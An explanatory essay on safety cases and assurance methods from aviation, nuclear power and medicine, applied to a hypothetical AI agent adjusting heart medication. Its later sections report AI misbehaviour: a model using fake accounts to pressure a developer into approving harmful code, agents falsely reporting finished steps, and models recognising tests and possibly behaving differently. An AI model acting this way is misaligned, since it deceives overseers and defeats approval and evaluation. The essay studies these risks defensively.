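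### Severity classes and failure targets in aviation

In the United States, manufacturers of large aircraft can follow the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers work out how each system could fail and classify every *failure condition* by how bad its effects would be. The worse the effects, the rarer the condition must be.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
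|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

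The one-in-a-billion target goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All system faults together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this would have been impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

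1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. In a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, a condition exactly at the limit would occur about once a century. If the aircraft had a hundred such conditions, one of them would occur about once a year. The FAA uses the figures to judge designs, not as goals for the accident rate, and it won't accept a good calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

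Nobody can test a system for long enough to confirm such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of its parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two faults, one of which can go unnoticed for several flights. If the hidden fault is present one time in 1,000 and the other occurs once in a million hours, the combined rate is once in a billion hours.

Multiplying fault probabilities works only if the faults are independent, so the FAA expects engineers to look for shared causes. For example, a burst tyre could damage two systems that sit close together, or a mechanic could make the same mistake on both. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't rely on one supposedly near-perfect part.

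Software needs a different approach because its faults come from design mistakes rather than wear. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Developers can instead use *development assurance*, a prescribed process for writing requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process gets stricter as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical software must trace their code back to requirements and test every decision in it.

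The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a flight crew error, so specialists judge whether the crew would notice a warning and could respond in time. They may test this in a simulator. If the crew couldn't do both, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

An AI agent that carries out a pilot's procedure fits neither treatment well. It is software, but nobody programmed its decisions line by line, and like a pilot, it can make mistakes in some situations and not in others. A manufacturer could not assume that the agent would respond correctly just because a trained person would.

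Aviation does use safety cases, for example in air traffic control and for military aircraft such as the Nimrod. But airliner certification relies largely on the classes, targets and processes described here.

### Observing flights that end normally

The FAA's calculations leave out the crew's mistakes, so airlines need another way to learn about them. One option is the voluntary Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers sit in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), which the agency still lists as active, explains how to run one.

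The observers record three kinds of event. A *threat* is a problem the crew did not cause but has to deal with, such as a thunderstorm or a dispatcher's mistake. An *error* is an action or omission by the crew that departs from what the crew or airline intended. An *undesired aircraft state* is a loss of safety margin caused by the crew's actions, such as an approach flown too fast. Observers also note who detected each error, how the crew responded and what happened next.

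Airlines' other sources of safety data depend on something going noticeably wrong. Flight recorders flag exceeded limits, and pilots report adverse events. LOSA observers record every phase of a flight, however it ends, so the airline also learns how crews handle problems successfully.

The method depends on pilots behaving as they normally would. A crew can refuse an observer, and observers record no names, dates or flight numbers. The airline must never use an observation to discipline anyone. The FAA warns that if pilots suspect management is spying on them, observers will see "angel" performance instead of their normal performance.

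Afterwards, a panel checks the recorded errors against the airline's manuals. If an observer marked a crew down for missing a callout that no manual requires, the panel deletes the entry. The airline then looks for patterns. If 5% of crews miss a required callout, the problem may lie with those crews, but if half miss it, the airline should probably look at the procedure, which may be confusing or come at a busy moment.

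*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports figures from an archive of more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. Observers saw at least one intentional breach of procedure on 49% of flights, commonly leaving out altitude callouts or running checklists from memory. On 4% of flights the approach was unstable. Crews abandoned only 3% of these approaches and landed uneventfully after 87%. In the other 10%, the aircraft landed long, short or well off the centreline. An airline that checked only landings would therefore have found nothing wrong with most of the unstable approaches.

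Flights with more intentional breaches also tended to have more unintentional errors, averaging 2.1 with no breach, 3.9 with one and 7.5 with two or more. All three groups faced about the same number of threats, so flight difficulty doesn't easily explain the difference. Tired or careless crews may make both kinds of mistake, in which case forbidding shortcuts would not prevent the unintentional errors. The archive covers only airlines that chose to take part and crews that agreed to an observer.

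Some airlines in the archive had unstable approaches on fewer than 1% of flights. They typically required the aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet above the airport, which gave crews more time to correct its speed, and they talked to pilots who had flown unstable approaches to find out why.

### Europe's proposed rules for AI in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards specific rules for AI in aviation. It sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. The levels in this table come from an EASA (2026) paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. The clinic examples are invented.

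| Level | What the AI does | Equivalent at the heart clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without direct interaction with a user or a link to decisions | Sorts archived blood tests |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | Warns a doctor about a possible interaction |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Writes an order that a pharmacist can stop |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Changes the dose alone |

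On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI. The draft, which is not yet a rule, covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their training and test data represent those conditions, and monitor the system once it is in use.

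The proposal limits how much harm an AI failure could cause. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA says it is "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" but doesn't specify the maximum. According to a summary on the website 120magl, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If so, nobody could use these specifications to justify an AI system in a role where the one-in-a-billion target applies.

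EASA would also forbid safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers could train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. The rule is simple to apply to a model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training), but it is less clear how it would apply to an agent that stores notes from one job and reads them during the next, since its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

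EASA will need a second proposal to link the general specifications to existing rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. EASA's September paper does not include the proposal in its list of recent AI work, so EASA had probably not issued it by then. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

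In June 2026, EASA released draft technical guidance that extends to more autonomous systems at Level 3, including operations with no human user present. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. EASA accepted comments until 12 August. The guidance prepares for later rules and doesn't approve any system.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work at its current level of maturity. EASA is more permissive, but it recognises that people may trust a system too much or too little. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, a problem illustrated by the doctors who abandoned correct answers after seeing an AI's wrong ones. EASA wants the person to have a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and a way to override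 the system.

EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that engineers use in their work. A tool may not need its own formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the developer should have to show that the tool is good enough for the risk involved.

### Nuclear safety cases and defence in depth

In Britain, nuclear site licences require safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence. One requires the operator to produce and assess safety cases for each stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. Another requires the safety case for an operation to identify the limits within which that operation is safe. These limits become operating rules for the plant, so staff who break one have gone outside what the safety case covers.

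The operator must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting any further safety measure unless the cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The ONR also sets numerical targets. It expects a new plant to keep the yearly risk of death from accidents below 1 in 10,000 for any one person off the site, and to aim for 1 in a million. An operator that meets a target must still make cheap improvements.

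Other licence conditions control the work more directly. The operator must have written instructions for operations that may affect safety, keep records of what staff did, and investigate and report incidents. It must also assess proposed modifications according to their importance for safety and review its safety cases periodically. An operator that wanted an agent to run part of a restart would have to fit the agent into all of these arrangements, whether or not the licence mentions AI.

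Nuclear designers also follow *defence in depth*, the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels:

1. Careful design and operation prevent faults.
2. Control systems detect and correct small deviations.
3. Safety systems handle the accidents that designers planned for.
4. Further equipment and procedures limit the damage if an accident becomes severe.
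5. Emergency services protect the public if radioactive material escapes.

The levels help only if a failure at one doesn't also disable the next. An agent that adjusts the coolant pumps during normal operation works at the second level. If it can also switch off the interlock, which belongs to the third, one bad decision could defeat both levels. Xiao and colleagues argue that giving an AI agent unconstrained authority to act would violate defence in depth.

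### An event tree with three branches

Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how well the barriers work together. They build an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

Here is a small example with invented figures. A reactor has shut down, but its fuel still needs cooling. The main coolant pump fails in this situation once every ten years. A backup pump should start automatically, and does 99 times in 100. If it doesn't, an operator has to start a reserve pump by hand, and succeeds nine times in ten.

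| Branch | Backup pump | Operator | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts | Not needed | Cooling continues | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| 2 | Fails | Starts the reserve pump | Cooling continues | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
| 3 | Fails | Fails to start it in time | Fuel damage | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |

Fuel damage from this cause would occur about once in 10,000 years. A full assessment adds up the damaging branches of many trees, so analysts can see which safeguards matter most.

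Unlike the FAA, nuclear engineers estimate the probability of operator error, using methods such as THERP. They also have to consider dependence between failures. Suppose a faulty flow sensor stops the backup pump from starting and also shows the operator a normal flow reading. At THERP's "high" level of dependence, the operator's chance of failure in the third branch rises from 10% to 55%. Fuel damage would then occur about once in 1,800 years.

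These human error figures are less reliable than the calculations make them seem. Xiao and colleagues point out that engineers developed early methods such as THERP mainly for analogue control rooms. Modern operators work through screens and menus, where they can lose track of which mode the system is in or get overloaded with information. The researchers' prototype estimates the operator's chance of error in real time, and its "safety gate" requires human approval for the agent's suggestions when the risk exceeds a threshold. A language model helps estimate this risk, so a safety case would need evidence for those estimates too.

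Regulators have begun to work out how AI fits into this system. In September 2024, the ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sorts possible uses by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. A program that searches maintenance records needs much less scrutiny than one that controls a safety system. The regulators expect developers to build on established nuclear engineering principles and to consider human factors and the AI's whole life cycle.

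Their paper offers principles and does not create a new route to a licence. A separate ONR report on the characteristics of AI lists several measures for dealing with AI failures, including designing the plant to tolerate them, having automatic systems supervise the AI, and having people supervise it. Tolerating failures is the easiest of these to defend in a safety case because it doesn't require a precise failure rate for the AI.

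### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or another fluid into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The FDA traced many of the problems to faults in design and engineering. Some pumps, for example, registered a single key press as several, so a nurse who pressed 5 once could have set a rate of 55.

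In 2010 the FDA proposed that manufacturers include an assurance case, its name for a structured safety argument, when they apply to sell a new or changed infusion pump. It kept this recommendation in its final December 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*. In the assurance case, the manufacturer has to trace each hazard, such as an overdose, through its possible causes to the evidence that the design controls them.

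The guidance is formally a recommendation, but a manufacturer that ignored it would have to satisfy the FDA another way. For most other devices, manufacturers submit test results and a risk analysis but no safety case. American medicine therefore uses safety cases mainly where a particular product had a bad record.

### Hazard logs in the English NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) applies safety cases to health software much more widely, through two standards. DCB0129 covers the company that makes a system, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or other organisation that uses it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered and experienced clinician. They also require a clinical safety case report and a *hazard log*, a record of each hazard, its causes and the measures that control it.

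An entry for the heart clinic might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent orders a dose that is unsafe with the patient's other medicines |
| Possible cause | The medicine list lacks potassium supplements that the patient buys without a prescription |
| Possible harm | A dangerous heart rhythm |
| Manufacturer's control | The software blocks any order without an interaction check on the current list |
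| Clinic's control | A nurse asks the patient about other medicines before each review |
| Evidence | Tests of the block, and an audit of how often nurses ask |
| Remaining risk | Severe harm, low likelihood |

The manufacturer can test the block but cannot control whether nurses ask the question. The clinic, which knows its nurses, may know very little about how the manufacturer tested the agent. Two standards make each responsible for the part it controls. However, a hazard can go unaddressed if each assumes the other has dealt with it, so they need to compare their logs.

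A hazard log is useful only if people keep adding to it. If the clinic finds a skipped check in a trace, the clinical safety officer should ask whether the log's estimate of likelihood is still right, even if the patient came to no harm. The manufacturer also needs to know, since other clinics use the same agent.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England has begun to review them. They already apply to AI. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, NHS England told suppliers and health organisations to comply with both. A scribe that leaves a drug allergy out of the notes can cause harm several steps later, so its hazard log has to cover how other people will use its output.

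### Structure, process and outcome

Long before AI, doctors debated whether to judge care by its results. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian divided the evidence about the quality of care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including the staff, equipment and organisation. Process is what happens when people give and receive care. Outcome is the effect on the patient's health.

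At the heart clinic, structure includes an up-to-date interaction database, process includes running the check before placing the order, and outcomes include the patient's potassium level a week later. Donabedian recognised that outcomes matter most to patients but thought they could be poor evidence about the quality of care. A patient can recover despite bad treatment or die despite excellent treatment, and some effects take years to appear.

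Process measures can also mislead, because the steps they check may do no good. Donabedian held that assessors need to know how process and outcome are connected before using either to judge quality.

Hospitals use this approach when they audit records to see whether patients received a recommended test or drug. These audits usually rely on what staff wrote down, which is weak evidence because a nurse can tick a box without doing the check. An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence for the same reason.

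### Medical rules for changing AI

The FDA's AI-specific guidance deals largely with how manufacturers test devices and change them after approval. In December 2024 the agency finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make to an AI model, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

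A plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically, whereas EASA has proposed banning learning in service. But the manufacturer still has to specify the limits beforehand. For example, it could plan to retrain a model on scans from a new type of scanner, but it couldn't use the plan to turn a tool that reads scans into one that prescribes drugs.

In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, covering their development, testing and monitoring in use. The guidance did not extend the infusion-pump assurance case to all of them. An AI agent doing the same work could therefore need a safety case in an English hospital but not in an American one.

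### What carries over to AI agents

LOSA may be the easiest of these practices to adapt. A clinic can keep a trace of every run and draw a random sample from ordinary work, so it doesn't need a spare seat for an observer or the crew's consent. It could also borrow the distinction between threats and errors. An incomplete medicine list is a threat, and the agent's failure to notice the gap is an error. If the agent skips the interaction check mostly when records are long, the clinic should look at how it supplies the records, just as an airline would look at a callout that half its crews miss.

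The FAA suggests that airlines ask at their second audit whether crews that now follow the checklist more often are also catching more errors, or whether the improvement is "simply cosmetic." The question applies equally well to agents, because a vendor could train an agent to run the interaction check every time without making it any better at using the result.

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) look for AI equivalents of the human weaknesses that safety engineers already know. They liken fatigue to an agent's loss of earlier instructions when it has too much material to process. Similarly, an agent under pressure to report success may complete only the first and last steps of a five-step task but report completing all five. They recommend treating such errors as unavoidable but manageable, as engineers do with human errors, and designing the surrounding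 system to contain them. They suggest limiting what the agent can do through its tools and giving data-heavy work to separate agents so that the main one doesn't lose track of its safety instructions.

The comparison with people has limits. Bellay and colleagues point out that a small change in a generative model's input can produce a large change in its output, which is the opposite of what engineers want from a component. A pharmacist who handles one patient correctly will probably handle a nearly identical patient correctly, but a clinic would have to test whether an agent does the same.

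A clinic or plant can start using hazard logs, severity classes and separate layers of protection immediately, without knowing the agent's failure rate. Aviation's numerical targets are harder to adopt because they are based on a safety record, and nobody has a comparable one for agents that adjust medication. Regulators derived the targets from the accident record of the time and a rough count of failure conditions, and decades of service have since given the FAA reason to keep them.

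Event trees have a similar problem because they need stable failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails to start because plants have run many similar pumps for years. If the clinic's agent writes 50 orders a day, it would take 60 days to collect the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below 0.1%. If the vendor replaced the model every three months, the clinic would have that evidence for only the last month of each version's use.

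The FAA also lets manufacturers use experience with similar, previously approved systems, but a vendor that replaces its agent's model can't assume that the new model is similar. Controlled updates like those EASA proposes would give organisations time to collect evidence about one version. A clinic that rents its model over the internet would need the vendor to promise not to change the model without notice.

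An engineer without a defensible failure rate for an agent can still draw the event tree and assume that the agent always fails. Suppose an agent replaced the operator in the cooling example. If it always failed, fuel damage would occur about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. If that rate were acceptable, the plant's safety case would not depend on the agent starting the reserve pump. The engineer would still need another branch for an agent that does something harmful, such as stopping a working backup pump.

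## Do safety cases work for general-purpose AI

A plant engineer can assume that an agent will always fail to start the reserve pump, but no such simple assumption covers everything else the agent might do. The heart clinic has the same difficulty. A vendor trained its agent's model to write essays, computer programs and legal letters as well as medication orders, and the clinic had no say in the training. The clinic can write the procedure, choose the tools and read the traces. However, the designer of a reactor interlock can explain why it stops the rods, and nobody can explain in the same way why the model ran the interaction check for one patient and skipped it for the next.

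The clinic's safety case will therefore need some claims about the model that only the vendor could support. Since 2024, AI researchers and safety engineers have debated whether developers can make convincing safety cases for such models.

### The proposals of 2024

Most of the early work concerned catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a developer could use. The clinic examples in this table are invented.

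| Argument | What the developer claims | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm even if it tried | The agent has no way to order opioids |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the system if it tried | The ordering software blocks any dose above 50 milligrams that no doctor has approved |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but won't | In tests, the agent uses the result of the interaction check |
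| Deference | AI advisers that have earned trust judge the system safe | A well-tested second model approves the agent for use |

An inability argument is the easiest of these to test, but it can't cover this job, because an agent that can order spironolactone can order the wrong dose. The clinic has to rely mainly on control, with some evidence that the agent is trustworthy for whatever the controls miss.

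*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components that a complete safety case should contain and sketches each one for an imaginary model. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.

| Component | What it does | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | State what "safe enough" means | The chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year |
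| Argument | Explains why the system meets the objectives | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Supports the claims in the argument | A report on possible risks, experts' views on which abilities are too dangerous, test results, outside testers' findings and a forecast of later improvements |
| Scope | States when the case applies | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and the developer must write a new case once its abilities grow past a set margin |

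Buhl and colleagues present this only as an illustration and don't claim that such a safety case would be sound. Nobody could confirm a risk of one in ten million per year by testing, so the case depends almost entirely on the argument that a model without certain abilities can't cause the event. If the experts overlooked a dangerous ability, good test results on the others would not show that the model is safe.

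Both papers were influential. Anthropic and Google DeepMind cited this line of work in their safety policies. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research topic.

### Tests at release or decisions during development

Proposals for AI safety cases draw on the authority of industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they adopt too little of those industries' method. As they describe it, an AI developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and then argues that it is safe to release. An established safety case starts with hazards and records what the designers did about each one, from the first plans until the system goes out of use. For an aircraft engine, they point out, most of the argument concerns how engineers designed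 it to prevent harm. Engineers also test engines, for example against bird strikes, but they don't justify an engine by saying that test planes haven't crashed.

For an AI model, a record of this kind might show that the developer removed material about chemical weapons from the training data. It might also show that, before building a new type of model, managers considered whether people would still be able to follow its written reasoning. Feakins and colleagues also want evidence about the developer's organisation. They disagree with a suggestion in later work that such evidence matters only for less capable systems, because a careful organisation matters more for a dangerous model that nobody fully understands than for a weak model. The Nimrod inquiry supports their view, as it found that people had come to regard fuel leaks as normal.

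Clymer and colleagues said they were concentrating on deployment decisions, but that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues also used deployment as their main example, but they wrote that a safety case could inform the decision to start a training run, and that in some settings people write one before the system exists and update it throughout its life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that discussion but consider it too brief.

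The sketch supports their complaint better than the surrounding text does. It describes how the imaginary developer trained the model, but only under "scope", as a fact about the product. None of the five items of evidence records a choice the developer made to reduce a hazard. The risk report comes closest because it at least requires someone to look for hazards.

The criticism describes the 2024 proposals fairly well, but not everything that followed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues from design. It concerns a model that developers train through debate, in which AI systems challenge each other's answers. It makes four main claims: the model has become good at debating, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it won't become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The first two are about what training achieved, and the third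 relies on continuing to train the model after release. The sketch also lists problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was convincing.

Arguing from design is also harder for AI than the engine comparison suggests. Engineers know a good deal about how a fan blade's shape and material affect what happens when a bird hits it, but developers know much less about how a change in training affects a model's later behaviour in someone else's software. If a developer removed the chemical weapons material, someone would still have to test whether the finished model had learned the same facts elsewhere. If a vendor told the clinic that it had trained its model on thousands of interaction checks, the clinic would still have to find out whether the agent runs them when a patient's record is long. Design records can help testers decide where to look and make a good result more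 believable, but they can't yet replace the tests.

### Who can do which part of the work

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, describe eight steps engineers use to establish the safety of a system such as an autopilot. This table applies those steps to the clinic.

| Step | At the clinic | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Patients, staff, records and ordering software | The clinic |
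| 2. State what the system must do | Adjust each patient's dose of spironolactone | The clinic |
| 3. Look for hazards | An order that is unsafe with the patient's other medicines | The clinic |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No order without an interaction check on the current list | The clinic |
| 5. Confirm that the requirements deal with the hazards | Ask what happens if the list itself is incomplete | The clinic |
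| 6. Specify how the system works | Describe the ordering software and the model | The software's supplier, but nobody can do it fully for the model |
| 7. Verify that the system meets its requirements | Test or analyse both | The same |
| 8. Write the safety case | Combine all of this into an argument | The clinic, with evidence from the vendor |

Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any system built on machine learning, because nobody understands in detail how the model produces a particular output. General-purpose models make steps 1 to 5 difficult too. Their developer doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to adjust heart drugs or to plan holidays, so it can't describe the environment or list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application has to do those steps. They suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to these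 builders. The clinic would probably want to know how often the model invents facts, whether it follows instructions as reliably at the end of a long record as at the start, and whether the vendor will keep the same version available.

Under this division of work, the clinic can do the steps that have gone wrong most often in aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure at step 7. The failures came from step 5, sometimes because of mistakes in steps 1 to 4. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor. But aviation's good record at step 7 depends on slow, expensive checks of code that people wrote and can read, and the clinic has no equivalent for the model.

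Bloomfield and Rushby also worry that developers are looking at the wrong risks. The commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focus on catastrophes that malicious users might cause. A model that invents a blood test result for an honest nurse would fall outside that focus, even though companies now put the most capable models into narrow products where such a mistake can injure someone.

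Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise how developers try to remedy unsafe behaviour. When one part of a system is hard to trust, engineers usually add a second, simpler part to contain it, but none of the corporate or national frameworks the two examined mentioned this. Developers instead looked for bad behaviour and adjusted the model to reduce it, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

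### Drawing a boundary around a capable agent

Feakins and colleagues, three safety researchers at the University of York, think the established methods remain suitable for AI if developers apply them properly. Austin Long, a doctoral student there, is less sure. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying these methods to a highly capable system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it relates to its surroundings.

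Long starts from the system boundary, the operating conditions and the intended use, which every safety case has to state. The boundary should enclose roughly what the designer controls, because a wider boundary would make engineers answer for things they can't control. The intended use normally excludes deliberate misuse.

An engineer can work out all three for a pump on paper, but a capable agent can change the facts they describe. For example, the agent at the simulated software company changed part of its environment when it renamed its own account "Alex Turner".

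XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a more serious case from one of AISI's own tests, in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve harmful code. The developer was presumably outside the test's intended boundary. The intended use is no easier to specify, because a general agent takes almost any request and works out its own way of fulfilling it. It can cause harm by a method that neither the designer nor the user had in mind, even when nobody misuses it.

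The best reply, at least for workflows, is that an organisation can deploy a narrow agent even if the model inside it is general. Suppose the clinic's agent has only four tools, which open the current patient's record, query the interaction database, submit an order for spironolactone and refer the patient to a doctor. The boundary then contains the agent, those tools and the ordering software. The operating conditions cover the clinic's adult heart patients, and the intended use is adjusting one drug. The agent can't rename an account or contact a stranger, because it has no tool for either.

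Bloomfield and Rushby give this approach some theoretical support. Engineers can define a range of conditions in which a system stays safe, then use a *guard*, a simple separate program, to keep the system within that range. For a reactor core, engineers need only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, not a detailed model of the core. At the clinic, a guard could block any order that breaks the interaction, dose or potassium rule, and engineers wouldn't need to know how the model works to build it.

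Limiting the agent's tools solves only part of the problem. The guard can stop a dangerous order, but it can't detect when a patient who needs a higher dose has been left on the old one. It also can't assess what the agent writes. A referral note that misdescribes a blood test could lead a doctor to approve a dose that the guard would otherwise have blocked. In the AISI test, the model likewise tried to get past a human approval step by influencing the approver. The limits also depend on the software that enforces them, so the safety case needs evidence that the agent can't reach anything beyond its four tools.

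The reply also doesn't help a company that sells an agent with a web browser, a payment card and an open-ended brief, which is closer to the kind of system Long has in mind. It works by giving up most of what makes a general-purpose agent attractive, which seems reasonable when the task is adjusting a heart drug.

### What developers do now

Developers' practice has moved towards what Feakins and colleagues asked for. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for these documents. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

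In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing describes the guidelines in more detail. The documents should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, confines it and monitors its actions. For example, staff should look for faulty training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. Several senior leaders review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

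The dissent report resembles the counter-cases in Assurance 2.0, and the alert rule sets in advance what will happen if monitoring finds a problem. Starting during training also makes sense given AISI's view, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. But OpenAI was still introducing the measures when it published them, so there is no record yet of how often a dissent report changes a decision. The guidelines also concern the dangers of training a model, so even an excellent case of this kind would give the clinic little evidence about whether the model can adjust spironolactone safely.

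Anthropic has published a long argument of its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers several threats, including misalignment, which means that a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend. Eight main claims support the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it:

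| Source of evidence | How unlikely it makes the problem |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's assessment of the models' behaviour | Unlikely |

The third row is evidence from development, which the 2024 sketch lacked. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims beneath it. Several weak claims can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. If models behave well mainly when they suspect they are being tested, the first and last rows could both be misleading for the same reason, just as one stuck flow sensor could give a false reading to both the agent and the interlock.

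METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

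In Clymer's terms, the reviewers accepted an argument from inability and doubted the arguments from control and trustworthiness. An argument from inability weakens as models become more capable, and this one may not hold for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

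The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that outsiders can verify such arguments yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. The clinic is in a better position because anyone with the logs can verify a claim such as "the agent submitted an order without a completed interaction check".

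### When a model suspects a test

Test results are evidence about ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Unlike a pump, a pilot can tell when they are being tested, which is why airlines promise not to punish anyone for what cockpit observers see. Current AI models can often recognise a test too, perhaps because the patient's record is unusually tidy or the temptation to misbehave looks contrived.

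AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for misaligned behaviour, in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test might still behave exactly as it would otherwise, but evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

To see how much evidence could be lost, take the worst case. Suppose the clinic's agent never skips the interaction check when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 96% of test runs. (The 96% comes from a different kind of test, so this is only an illustration.) After 3,000 runs with no skipped checks, the rule of three would normally put the rate of skipped checks below 0.1%. But only 4% of the runs, or 120, show what the agent does when it believes the patient is real:

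3 ÷ 120 = 2.5%

The bound is 25 times weaker, although the test record looks the same. The clinic would need 75,000 runs of the same kind to get back to a bound of 0.1%.

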